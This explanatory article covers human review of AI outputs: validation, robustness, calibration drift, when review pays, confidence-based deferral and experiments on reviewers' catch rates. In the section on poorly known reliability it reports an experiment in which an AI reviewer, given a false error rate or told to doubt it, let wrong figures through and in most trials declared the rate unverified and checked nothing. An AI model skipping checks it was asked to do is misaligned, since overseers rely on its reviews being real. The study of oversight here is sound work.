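# Human validation of AI outputs, and how far decisions should rely on a model's tested reliability

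## Checking AI outputs and deciding how much to rely on them

Organisations use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to read medical scans, score loan applicants, forecast storms, draft legal documents and write software. All of these systems make mistakes. An organisation that acts on their outputs must decide whether a person checks each output before it takes effect, and how much weight the output gets in the decision. The first choice doesn't settle the second. A hospital may give AI readings too much weight even though a doctor looks at every one, while a weather service may publish an automatic forecast that nobody has checked and give it the weight its past accuracy justifies.

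Output validation means checking a particular output before anyone uses it. For instance, a radiologist compares an AI-written report with the patient's scan, then signs, corrects or rejects it. Model validation means testing the system on many cases with known answers to learn how often, where and how badly it errs. The radiologist's check can protect this patient but reveals little about the next one, while the error rate from model validation doesn't show whether the report on the screen is wrong. According to *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, researchers use the word "validation" inconsistently, and readers may wrongly take "validated" to mean approved for clinical use, although many models that have undergone some form of validation perform poorly.

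The person who checks an output is the reviewer, and a decision by the reviewer that departs from the output is an override. Reviewers are part of what *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) calls human oversight, in which people deliberately monitor a system and intervene to reduce risk. The paper distinguishes three types. In real-time oversight, someone corrects single outputs before harm occurs. In systemic oversight, developers watch performance over many cases and retrain or redesign the system. Compliance oversight enforces regulations and contracts. In the paper's example of an AI tool that looks for bleeding in head scans, the radiologist overrides a false alarm on one patient, a clinical safety officer looks for patterns in the false alarms, and a governance committee restricts the tool to certain groups of patients. A hospital needs the safety officer even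 if its radiologists are excellent, because the tool doesn't improve when radiologists correct its errors without reporting them.

Under full review, a person checks every output. Under selective review, a person checks only some, usually those that look doubtful. Under monitoring alone, staff track the totals and nobody checks individual outputs. Selective review can save a lot of work. *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (2026), which deals with databases that software compiles from scientific papers, describes a suspicion score for each record. Reviewers who start with the most suspicious records face a few hundred checks instead of the ten thousand that a complete audit would take.

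### Measuring robustness

Developers normally report how accurate a system is on data similar to the data they built it with. Robustness is how well that accuracy holds up when data, users or conditions differ. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) define the usual terms in medicine in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*. Internal validation tests a model on the population that supplied its development data, for instance by holding some patients back from development. External validation tests it on new patients, either from the same place at a later time (temporal validation) or from somewhere else (geographic validation).

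A model often performs differently at a new site. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems that use the same commercial software to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The researchers set the alarm at each site to a sensitivity of 60%, meaning it caught 60% of true cases. Specificity, the share of patients without sepsis whom the alarm does not flag, then ranged from 83% to 96%, and the share of alarms that were right ranged from 13% to 26%. Reaching 60% sensitivity required an alarm threshold of 14 at one site and 37 at another, although every site had tuned the model on its own past patients. In radiology, *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* reviewed six models and found that all of them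 did worse on outside data, with the largest drops often in specificity.

One reason is that a model can pick up features of a hospital instead of those of a disease. Van Calster and colleagues describe a system that predicted hip fractures from X-rays with a c-statistic of 0.78. The c-statistic is the chance that a model ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. When researchers compared only patients who were alike in age, pain and similar traits, the c-statistic fell to 0.67. When they also matched patients by scanner type and the priority of the X-ray order, it fell to 0.52.

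A model's performance can also decline over time at the site where it first tested well. EuroSCORE, a model that estimates the risk of dying after heart surgery, predicted an average risk of 5.6% at the start of a study of operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011, when 4.1% of patients died. By the end it predicted 7.6%, and 2.8% died. Its ranking of patients showed no systematic decline over those years, but its calibration, the match between a system's stated confidence and how often it is right, got worse. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four clinical AI systems after deployment and similarly found that calibration often drifted before ranking did. Missing inputs and late data gave earlier warning than patient outcomes, which took time to arrive. How common such decline is remains uncertain. *High Time for Pathology AI* cites a study that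 found it in 91% of 128 combinations of model and dataset, but cautions against reading that as the share of pathology tools that will degrade. It recommends that departments set warning and stop levels in advance.

A single average can also hide large differences between groups. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) measured a specificity of 87.6% for the sepsis software at a hospital network near Boston. Specificity was 99.2% among patients under 34 but 67.8% among those over 69, while sensitivity was 35% in the younger group and 67% in the older. Staff on a geriatric ward who relied on the overall specificity would get far more false alarms than they expected.

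Testers can also create difficult conditions on purpose. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) gave six leading models medical questions with and without their accompanying images. Without the images, GPT-5's score on questions from the New England Journal of Medicine fell only from 81% to 68%. On 175 questions that clinicians had judged impossible to answer without the image, it still scored 38%, where guessing would give 20%. On a set of 40 questions, GPT-5's score fell from 83% to 52% when the researchers replaced the images so that a different answer became correct. Part of its original score therefore came from something other than reading images. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) found no significant difference in ordinary accuracy among the models it compared, but their scores on a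 performance index differed by up to 7.8-fold when the patient's story contained realistic noise.

### What a test result leaves open

Any measured error rate comes from a sample, so the true rate may be higher. Suppose a system makes no errors in 300 independent tests. If its true error rate were 1%, the chance of that result would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. The upper limit on its error rate is therefore about 1% at 95% confidence. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) gives the upper limit after n error-free tests as 1 − α^(1/n), where α is 0.05 for 95% confidence. Lowering the limit to one error in a thousand takes about 2,995 error-free tests.

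These figures are valid only if the tests are independent, and often they are not. Invoices from one supplier share a template, so a system that misreads one may misread them all, and 300 invoices from a handful of suppliers provide much less information than the formula implies. Accuracy can also vary between sites. Van Calster and colleagues cite a model of deaths from COVID-19 that researchers tested on 24 groups of patients. On average, 0.65 deaths occurred for each one the model predicted, but the expected range at a new site was 0.23 to 1.89. A hospital adopting the model could not tell from these results whether it would overstate or understate the risk there.

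The count also depends on what the testers call an error. *One note in three* (2026) examined clinical notes from three AI scribes, which are programs that listen to a consultation and write it up. The share of notes with a flagged fault rose from 28% to 97% when only the standard of review changed. An error rate is hard to use without its definition of an error, and two suppliers' rates are comparable only if both used the same definition.

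### When a review pays

Let p be the share of outputs that are wrong and L the loss from each error that nobody catches. L expresses the stakes: the harm done if someone acts on a wrong output, including how far anyone can reverse it. Without review, the expected loss per output is p·L. A reviewer detects a share d of the wrong outputs, the catch rate, and this leaves a loss of p·(1 − d)·L. The reviewer also changes a share f of the correct outputs for the worse, the wrong override rate, with a loss of M each time. Each review costs c in time and delay. Review pays when the loss it prevents is larger than the loss it adds:

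p·d·L > c + (1 − p)·f·M

In one example, 5% of a model's outputs are wrong and each error causes a loss of 1,000. A reviewer catches half the errors but spoils 2% of the correct outputs, at a loss of 200 each, and costs 10 per review. Without the reviewer, the expected loss is 50 per output. With the reviewer, it is 38.8, made up of 25 from missed errors, 3.8 from spoiled outputs and 10 for the review. The table compares this case with two others that have the same values for f, M and c.

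| Error rate p | Catch rate d | Loss L | Loss prevented | Loss and cost added | Does review pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 1,000 | 25 | 13.8 | Yes |
| 5% | 15% | 1,000 | 7.5 | 13.8 | No |
| 1% | 50% | 10,000 | 50 | about 14 | Yes |

In the second row, the reviewer does the same work for the same pay but makes matters worse. At an error rate of 5%, the break-even catch rate is about 28%, and whether a reviewer reaches it has to be measured. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, lowers the catch rate, sometimes by a lot. Review is worth more in the third row than in the first, even though the system is five times as accurate, because each error costs ten times as much.

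Lonkar reaches the same rule in a more compact form that treats missed errors and wrong changes alike. Review is worthwhile when it lowers the error rate by more than c/L. An organisation therefore cannot use a single confidence level to decide when to review, because L may differ by orders of magnitude between fields on the same invoice. Lonkar also asks organisations to record errors that reviewers corrected, errors they accepted, correct outputs they changed and cases they passed on as unresolved. An organisation can estimate d and f from these records and an independent audit that establishes the right answers.

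The share of errors a reviewer catches depends partly on how long they spend checking. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) models checking as a search in which the chance of missing an error falls by the same proportion each minute. If finding an error takes 5 minutes on average, a 5-minute check catches 63% of errors and a 10-minute check catches 86%. If an error also takes ten minutes to repair now but ten hours to undo later, the reviewer should check for about 9 minutes when 5% of drafts are wrong and about 12 minutes when 10% are. In both cases, 0.85% of drafts still contain an error when they go out. In this model, a better AI system makes the work faster but leaves the final error rate unchanged, until the system's own error rate drops below 0.85% and checking is no longer worthwhile. Lijo reports that this exact result doesn't hold if the chance of missing an error falls with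 time in a different way.

Whether an AI tool is worth using depends as much on how easy its outputs are to check as on how accurate they are. *The Checking Problem* (2026) contrasts extracting fields from a document with work that calls for judgement. A reviewer can confirm an extracted field by glancing at the source, so the tool is worthwhile even if every output is reviewed, whereas checking a judgement takes nearly as much work as making it afresh. The paper advises buyers to ask suppliers whether a system can detect its own errors and whether its citations are traceable, since those properties determine how much work the review will take.

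### Letting the system refer its doubtful cases

In selective review based on confidence, the system decides the cases where its confidence is high and refers the rest to a person. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to Chow, who in 1970 derived the best tradeoff between errors and refusals to answer. Later work describes this tradeoff in terms of coverage, the share of cases the system decides alone, and risk, its error rate on those cases.

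Reviewing only the least confident outputs can reduce losses considerably. Using the figures from the first row of the table, suppose the least confident fifth of outputs contains four-fifths of the errors. One in five of these outputs is then wrong, and reviewing each one prevents a loss of 100 on average, at a cost of about 13. Only 1.25% of the other outputs are wrong. Reviewing each of those would prevent a loss of about 6 on average, at a cost of about 14, so the organisation should leave them unreviewed. The average loss per output is then about 33, compared with 39 if every output is reviewed and 50 if none is.

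*Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) first uses a held-out set of questions to convert the model's stated confidence into a calibrated probability, then lets the model answer alone only when that probability is above a threshold. To choose the threshold, *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) measures the error rate among the answers that each candidate threshold would let through, adds a margin for sampling error, and picks the most permissive candidate that still meets the target error rate. Lonkar adds a rule that if no threshold meets the target, the system does not qualify to decide alone, and nobody may relax the threshold after seeing the test errors.

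All of this depends on calibration. If confidence is unrelated to correctness, the referred fifth contains only a fifth of the errors, and the average loss in the example rises from 33 to about 48, hardly better than with no review. Changed conditions can cause this. Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested 16 image models on satellite pictures with simulated cloud and other disturbances. Under the heaviest cloud, average accuracy fell to 15%, yet the models' confidence was still so high that almost no cases were referred. Two common methods of correcting confidence did not fix the problem, and another helped under cloud only by making calibration worse on clear pictures. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) notes that the statistical guarantee no longer holds when the calibration data differ from the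 cases in use.

*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) warns that the confidence a model states in words or numbers may reflect learned rhetoric, that its calibration may transfer poorly to specialised fields, and that a supplier's update can alter that calibration. The paper also warns that users may trust a precise number too much even when calibration is good on average.

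The practical defence is to keep checking some of the cases that the system did not refer. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates this for SNAP, the US food assistance programme. When the AI flagged only 60% of the errors it could detect, 17 jurisdictions reached the target if staff reviewed only flagged cases, and 25 did if they also continued ordinary review of unflagged cases. Ordinary review finds kinds of error that the AI cannot detect. The simulation also separates finding an error from fixing it. In its standard case, the AI flags 80% of detectable errors and reviewers correct 80% of those, so d in the review formula should be 64%, the share of detectable errors that are corrected.

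### How far an output should move a decision

Suppose that 1% of people have a condition and that a system detects it with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. Among 10,000 people, the system flags 90 of the 100 who have the condition and 495 of the 9,900 who do not. The probability that a flagged person has the condition is therefore 90 in 585, or about 15%. The same result can be found by multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 99 by the likelihood ratio for a positive output, which is sensitivity divided by (1 − specificity), or 18 here.

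If the system moves to a place where its specificity is 80%, it flags 1,980 healthy people and the likelihood ratio drops to 4.5. A positive output looks the same on the screen in both places, but here it raises the probability from 1% to only about 4%.

Whether 15% or 4% is enough to act on depends on the decision threshold, the probability above which acting is better than not acting. If acting needlessly does harm A and failing to act when needed does harm B, the threshold is A/(A + B). A threshold of 10% means that a missed case is nine times as bad as a needless intervention. Van Calster and colleagues use 10% in their example of a biopsy for aggressive prostate cancer, where overstating the risk leads to many unnecessary biopsies. With that threshold, a positive output justifies action in the first setting but not in the second. The decision reverses if specificity falls below about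 92%, little more than three percentage points lower than in the first setting.

Even within one hospital network, the share of correct alarms depends on whether one counts patients or predictions. Tuttle and colleagues found that 14.5% of the patients whom the sepsis software flagged went on to develop sepsis. When they judged each hourly prediction separately, only 4% of the positive ones came before sepsis. A doctor who must respond to each alarm as it comes needs the 4% figure.

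A system's reliability determines how far its output should change a belief. When several systems estimate the same quantity, as in hurricane forecasting, reliability also determines how much weight each one gets. The stakes determine the threshold for action and how much testing is worth doing. In the review example, where review catches 50% of errors and each error costs 1,000, review costs more than it saves once the error rate falls below about 2.8%. An organisation that wants to be 95% sure of being under that level needs 107 clean tests. If an error costs 10,000, the break-even rate drops to 0.28% and the number of clean tests rises to about 1,070. A record of 300 tests without an error is therefore enough to drop the review in the first case, but far too few in the second. Lijo's rule of thumb for the number of clean tests needed is three divided by the break-even error rate.

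### When reliability is poorly known

Many organisations do not know how well a system works in their own setting. Suppose a clinic thinks it equally likely that specificity there is 95% or 80%. For the next patient, it should use the average, 87.5%, which gives a patient with a positive output about a 7% probability of having the condition, below the 10% threshold. (It would be a mistake to average the two earlier answers, 15% and 4%, to get almost 10%, because a positive output is more likely if specificity is 80%.) The clinic's uncertainty is therefore enough to rule out acting on a positive output alone, even though it has no evidence that the system performs badly.

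Doubt about a model's specificity also makes local testing more valuable, since a modest trial could show whether it is nearer 95% or 80%, and so settle what to do about every later patient. Wong and colleagues and Van Calster and colleagues both recommend such a trial before a hospital uses a model. Until the results arrive, trusting the model too little is safer than trusting it too much. In Lijo's model, a reviewer who believes the system is ten times as reliable as it is loses 33.5 minutes per task once missed errors are counted, while one who believes it is ten times less reliable loses 7 minutes to unnecessary checking.

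For an AI reviewer, a warning that an error rate is unverified is a weak substitute for the measured rate. Lijo had an AI model review drafts of financial briefs, 30% of which contained a wrong figure. When told the true rate, the model let no wrong figures through. When told the rate was 3%, it let one through in 22.5% of briefs. In another trial, Lijo repeated the false rate but told the model to treat such claims as unverified. In 26 of 40 reviews, the model called the rate unverified and then checked nothing. The experiment tested only one AI reviewer, whose instructions stated the costs of checking, so it doesn't show how people would behave.

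### Reasons for review other than catching errors

Accountability is one of the arguments for human review that would hold even if the reviewer never caught an error. When a decision harms someone, a person with authority over it should be there to explain it and answer for it. Gaube and colleagues warn that an organisation may give a reviewer the responsibility without the means to prevent harm, making the reviewer a scapegoat for failures of design. They ask whether the reviewer has the information, the skill, the authority and a workable way to intervene. A reviewer with thirty seconds per case and no power to stop the process lacks most of these.

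People affected by a decision also have a right to be heard, which some laws protect. Someone refused a loan or a benefit may want to dispute the facts or argue that the rule should not apply, and needs a hearing from someone who can change the result. A system's high accuracy on past cases does not provide that. In *Beyond Explainability*, Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel (2025) argue that regulators should put more weight on testing systems before and after deployment, especially where nobody can explain how a system works, with human oversight as a fallback for sensitive uses. This is persuasive as a way to reduce errors, but it does less for an applicant who wants a hearing, and they themselves say that testing must not become an excuse for opacity.

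Human review can also bring in facts that the system lacks. A credit model's data may show that an applicant's income halved six months ago. A loan officer who phones the applicant may learn that they were on parental leave and have since returned to full pay. More testing of the model would not reveal this, because it is not in the data. A reviewer who sees only the model's inputs and score would miss it too, so an organisation that wants this benefit has to give reviewers time and access to the person concerned.

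## Experiments on people asked to find AI errors

Whether review is worthwhile depends on the catch rate and the wrong override rate. Researchers can measure both by giving people outputs already known to be right or wrong. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, showed 2,784 people ten tables from corporate reports on greenhouse gas emissions. Each table came with a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted, such as a company's direct emissions in 2020, and participants either accepted it or flagged it as wrong. The researchers had written the figures by hand to control the errors, which they modelled on mistakes language models commonly make in this task. They scored only the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong figure.

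### Errors that reviewers could have found

Participants judged about two-thirds of the figures correctly, but how many errors they caught varied greatly with the kind of error. They caught 82% of simple slips, such as two confused digits, and about 77% of figures that belonged to a different year or category. When spotting the error required understanding the reporting rules, they caught only 31%. Only 21% of participants recognised that one figure was correct, which required knowing two ways of counting emissions from purchased electricity. People spent about 55 seconds on a figure whether or not they judged it correctly, so a supervisor could not have used response times to find their mistakes.

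The researchers varied three conditions at random. Half the participants had to type the correct value whenever they flagged an error. This group flagged fewer figures, so they missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures. Their accuracy was slightly higher (68% against 66%), though a regression adjusting for participants' characteristics showed no difference. Beck and colleagues stress the missed errors, but with four wrong figures in seven, the two effects roughly cancelled out. Where only one output in twenty is wrong, a reviewer has far more chances to wrongly change a correct output than to miss a wrong one. The extra step might then improve results, unless a missed error does much more harm than a needless change.

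The other two conditions made no meaningful difference. The first three figures were all correct for some participants and all wrong for others, but this early impression of the AI did not affect how they judged the other seven. A bonus of £0.75 for the most accurate tenth of participants did not raise accuracy either.

Attitudes to AI mattered more than any of this. A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants had answered six questions about AI and automation. Those with less favourable views caught more errors and were more accurate overall, but also rejected more correct figures. The pattern held after adjustment for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent. Attitudes cannot be assigned at random, so some other difference between sceptics and enthusiasts may explain the pattern. The experiment also had no group that read the tables without AI figures, so it cannot show whether the figures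 made people worse at the task.

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) isolated the effect of believing that an error comes from an AI by attributing the same wrong mark to either a colleague or an algorithm. They showed each of 1,339 Greek teachers a piece of student work marked 5 out of 10, with an on-screen list of which of the student's five answers were right. In one version four were right, so the fair mark was 8 and the given mark was too harsh. In the other only one was right, so the fair mark was 2 and the given mark was too lenient. Teachers then gave their own mark.

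When the given mark was too harsh, the teachers' marks were on average 1.4 points from the fair one if they thought the harsh mark came from a colleague, and 1.6 points if they thought it came from an algorithm. After adjustment for the teachers' characteristics and location, the difference was 0.3 points, or 22% of the gap for marks attributed to a colleague. When the given mark was too lenient, the average gap was 1.9 points for a colleague and 1.8 for an algorithm, which is not a significant difference.

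The wrong mark therefore seems to have influenced teachers much more than its label did. The suggested mark was three points off, and even when it was attributed to a colleague, teachers' own marks were still off by roughly half that amount, although they could work out the fair mark from the list. Some of the remaining difference may reflect their own views on marking, since every group saw a suggested mark before marking the work.

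The extra deference to a harsh algorithm was larger among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees or were confident with technology, though Goulas and colleagues caution that some of the subgroup estimates overlap. They suggest that teachers take strictness as a sign of competence. The evidence for this is weak, because they asked about competence only after teachers had given their marks, and teachers rated the algorithm as less competent than a colleague even when the mark was harsh.

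### Advice with a built-in bias

Some systems make the same mistake on every case of a certain kind. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested whether a warning protects people from such a system. Participants played doctors diagnosing a fictional disease by judging whether a tissue sample had more dark or light cells. A simulated AI gave advice on 60 samples and was wrong on all ten that had one particular mix of cells. Participants then classified 25 more samples without the AI. The table shows how often they misclassified samples with the mix the AI had got wrong.

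| Experiment | Information about the AI | Errors with the AI on | Errors after it was off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (175 students) | "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 1 | "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | None | 29% | 19% |
| 2 (198 people online) | General warning | about 17% | about 14% |
| 2 | No warning | about 30% | about 28% |
| 3 (243 people online) | General warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | No warning | 35% | 24% |
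| 3 | General warning, but no AI at any point | 4% | 6% |

In the first experiment, the difference between the wordings "20% wrong" and "80% correct" was not statistically significant, so the evidence that wording matters is weaker than the averages suggest. In the second, errors fell by almost half when people were given a general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. In the third, which repeated the second, the warning had hardly any effect while the AI was on. People who worked alone made very few errors on the same samples, so the AI's advice caused most of the mistakes. Once the AI was turned off, the warned group no longer differed significantly from people who had never used it, while the unwarned group still did. A warning may therefore help people's later independent judgement more than it helps the review itself.

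Knowing the AI's overall error rate did little to help students reject its wrong advice. Students given no information about this rate estimated it at 22% on average, not far from the true 17%, yet they followed wrong advice more often than the other groups. They had noticed that the AI made errors but did not consistently spot which answers were wrong.

In hiring or lending, a reviewer cannot find the right answer just by looking closely. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024), at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, studied such decisions in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. They first had 528 people add up numbers against the clock and decide how much of a loan to pay back, then built models to predict who would do well or repay. These people became the applicants in twelve pairs, and 1,411 hiring and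 banking professionals in Italy and Germany chose between the two applicants in each pair. Some professionals had no AI advice, some had advice from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and some had advice from a "generic" model that used both. The screen showed how each trait contributed to an applicant's grade, and the instructions included a warning that relying on the generic model might lead to discrimination.

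The professionals often ignored the AI's advice. Even when it graded one applicant two steps above the other, they chose the higher-graded applicant only about 55% of the time. They followed the fair model no more than the generic one, and most would have earned more by always following the AI. Gaudeul and colleagues call this tendency to distrust automated advice "algorithm aversion" and contrast it with automation bias.

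Even so, the generic model changed who got chosen. Without AI, participants favoured women. This preference disappeared with the fair model and reversed with the generic one. The generic model also led participants to discriminate against Italian applicants, and the fair model did not remove nationality bias. A reviewer can thus reject much of a system's advice and still pass on its bias, because the advice they accept is all biased in the same direction, and counting overrides would not reveal this.

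People may follow biased advice more closely when they have little other information. HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes a University of Washington experiment in which the qualified candidates had equal credentials and participants' choices mirrored the AI's bias.

### Answers that reviewers could not have produced themselves

Scalable oversight is the search for ways people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do. In an encouraging 2022 study by Bowman and colleagues, people who chatted with a language model answered difficult questions better than either people or the model did alone. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the study's data in *Confirmation Bias*. On a test of factual knowledge, people who ended up with the right answer had sent the model 4.5 messages on average, compared with 5.6 for those who ended up with a wrong one,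 and people who sent no messages did best.

They suggest that many participants answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40 questions out of 100, and the model gets 70% right whether or not the person knows the answer. The person would score 82 (40 plus 70% of the other 60) without detecting a single error. As questions get harder, the person knows fewer of the answers, and the joint score falls towards the model's own. The reanalysis doesn't prove that people did this, since hard questions could lead both to longer chats and to more wrong answers. A second test, about stories too long to read in the time allowed, showed no link between the number of messages and accuracy.

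In an experiment with 192 people, the model alone answered 75% of questions correctly. People who could chat with it scored 69%, and people who also read its arguments for both possible answers scored 73%.

Recchia and colleagues then gave reviewers much more time. They hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation of Lojban, an artificial language. For each question, participants first estimated how likely each answer was to be right. They then read an answer by OpenAI's GPT-4, knowing that it was usually but not always right, and researched the question online for about 20 minutes before giving a final probability. Half of them also received GPT-4's suggestions on what to look up. Final accuracy was 73% with the suggestions and 74% without, while GPT-4's own answers were right 75% of the time. Participants would have done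 about as well by accepting every GPT-4 answer without the roughly 16 hours of research each of them did.

After their research, participants were on average more confident in GPT-4's answers than before, even when the answers were wrong. Several explained that they had found nothing to contradict the AI. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes.

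However, some rise in confidence is reasonable when a search finds no error. Suppose an answer has a 75% chance of being right and a search would expose 30% of wrong answers. If the search finds nothing, the chance that the answer is right rises to 81%. But it is a mistake to treat a weak search as a strong one. These searches were probably weak, since experts thought that only 39% of GPT-4's suggestions on the questions it got wrong would help a non-expert find the right answer. Lijo's model of checking, in which each extra minute lowers the chance of missing an error, does not fit reviewers who lack the knowledge to recognise the error.

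In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied the checking of factual claims in AI outputs. They used an AI's rating where the AI was confident and a human rating elsewhere, and the combination was more accurate than either alone.

Suppose the AI in such a division refers its 20 least confident cases out of 100 to a person. If the person is right and the AI wrong on five of them, and the reverse is true on four, the division adds one correct answer in 100 compared with using the AI alone. In the other 11 referred cases, both are right or both are wrong, so referral makes no difference. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) notes that people and AI must make different errors, and that there must be a way to exploit the difference.

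*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested a wider range of tasks and reports that using confidence scores to decide which items to refer to people gained only 0.4 percentage points over the AI alone. People were right where the AI was wrong on 8.9% of items, so even perfect referral could have added no more than 8.9 points. The share of items where people can correct the AI is likely to shrink as AI systems improve.

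### Comparing the pair with the better of the two

A person with an AI can do better than the person alone and still do worse than the AI alone. A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone covered 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023. According to the summary in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64 standard deviations but fell short of whichever was better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.23. When the person was better than the AI, the pair beat the person by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the pair fell short of the AI by 0.54. *Confirmation bias* (2025), the longer version of the paper by Recchia and colleagues, adds that pairs tended to lose in decision tasks and to gain in tasks that called for new content. Taken separately, the studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall effect in either direction.

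The review formula can explain this pattern. If a missed error and a spoiled output do equal harm, a reviewer improves on an AI only when p·d is larger than (1 − p)·f. If the AI errs 30% of the time, a reviewer who catches half the errors can wrongly override up to 21% of the correct outputs before review does harm. If the AI errs 5% of the time, the limit for the same reviewer is 2.6%. A reviewer who is no worse than before can therefore go from helping to harming because the AI has improved.

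The same team has since automated the meta-analysis so that it updates itself. *AutoAnalysis* (2026) covers 1,955 comparisons with people working alone and finds that people with AI did better by 0.53 standard deviations on average. But they did worse than whichever of the person or the AI was better alone, by 0.35 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.52). Newer AI has not solved this problem on average, though results differ greatly between studies. Only 171 of the comparisons also tested the AI alone, so in most of this research it is impossible to tell whether the person added anything to the AI.

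### Remedies

Explaining the AI's output is a popular way to help people catch its errors, but it has a poor record. Vicente and Matute note that the 2024 meta-analysis found no significant effect of explanations on how well people and AI performed together. *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, in The Parliament Magazine, describes an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor advice over several rounds, even with an explanation of how the algorithm worked. Jain and colleagues found that human fact-checkers relied too much on the AI when they saw its explanation, confidence and verdict. Showing them only search results and evidence worked better, perhaps because they then had to reach a verdict themselves. For an organisation, this suggests displaying the source passage next to the output and leaving out the AI's argument for it.

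Incentives have done little so far. The bonus in *Bias in the Loop* was small and went to only one participant in ten, so a larger or more certain reward might work. But the Joint Research Centre paid its participants based on how well their chosen applicant performed, and they still turned down advice that would have earned them more. Incentives also cannot help people catch errors they lack the knowledge to recognise.

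The evidence on warnings is mixed. The general warning that worked in Vicente and Matute's second experiment had little effect on AI-assisted work in their third, and they cite earlier studies in which people followed wrong advice despite a warning. The Joint Research Centre told people that one model could lead them to discriminate, but they followed it as often as the fair one. None of Vicente and Matute's warnings identified the samples the AI got wrong. An organisation that has measured errors by type of case could tell reviewers which types the AI gets wrong most often, which is likely to be more useful than a reminder that AI is fallible. Megalokonomou, one of the researchers behind the experiment with teachers, takes a similar view in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*. The team is developing training that shows teachers how and when their judgement is likely to fail, but has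 not yet reported results.

Recording one's own judgement before seeing the output is meant to keep the output from influencing it. Recchia and colleagues' freelancers all did this and still became more confident in wrong answers. Since none of them skipped this step, the experiment cannot show whether they would have done worse without it. A first judgement is probably worth little when the reviewer is close to guessing. A reviewer with a good first judgement must still combine it with the AI's, and experts can give the AI's too little weight rather than too much, as radiologists did in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026). Using the human rating for some cases and the AI's for others avoids the need to combine them.

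An organisation can mix known errors, called seeded errors, into the work to keep reviewers alert. None of these experiments tests this method properly. The closest is the condition in *Bias in the Loop* that began with three wrong figures, which did not make participants more watchful. However, nobody told them that the figures were wrong, whereas a workplace could tell reviewers at once that they had missed a seeded error. Beck and colleagues propose spreading such checks throughout the task and adapting the task to the results.

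Seeding can also measure the catch rate. If reviewers find 40 of 50 planted errors, their catch rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 67% to 89%. This estimate is valid only if the planted errors resemble the real ones. A company that planted only confused digits among its emissions figures would measure a catch rate of about 82%, while its reviewers might be missing two-thirds of the errors involving the reporting rules.

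### From short tasks to professional work

Experiments usually plant errors at a far higher rate than real systems make them. In *Bias in the Loop*, more than half of the scored figures were wrong. Suppose reviewers judged both right and wrong figures with 67% accuracy, and the system they were checking erred 5% of the time. Out of every 100 figures, they would catch about three of the five errors and wrongly flag about 31 of the 95 correct figures. Real reviewers would soon notice that most of their objections were unfounded and would object less, so they would catch fewer errors and wrongly flag fewer correct figures. The experiment therefore gives no direct estimate of how often reviewers do either at work.

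Most of the participants were also students, freelancers or people recruited online, with no training in the subject. Training should help people spot errors that require knowledge of the rules, but it doesn't guarantee a good catch rate. The Greek teachers, for example, were marking school work, which is part of their profession. Digital Health Insights reports experiments in which doctors appeared no better than lay people at identifying an AI's classification errors.

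Professionals usually have more information about a case at work than in an experiment. Some of the teachers commented that they consider a student's illness, learning difficulties or family circumstances, but the experiment included none of this information. The hiring and banking professionals also saw their value in judging an applicant's particular situation, but they were given only six traits. Both experiments may therefore underestimate what reviewers contribute when they have the missing facts.

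Reviewers could become better or worse at finding errors over a longer period. The teachers each marked one piece of work, and the people checking emissions figures saw ten tables. Someone who reviews hundreds of outputs a week may get tired or stop looking after a long run of correct ones, but may also learn where the system tends to fail. To learn this, reviewers have to find out afterwards which of their decisions were right, and the professionals Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed complained that they rarely do.

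## Breast cancer screening in Sweden, where an AI score sets the number of readers

In most organised European screening programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram (breast X-ray). If they disagree or both see something suspicious, the case is usually discussed further before the woman is recalled for more tests, as *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* explains. The European Commission's breast cancer initiative (ECIBC) recommends double reading over single reading, but only conditionally.

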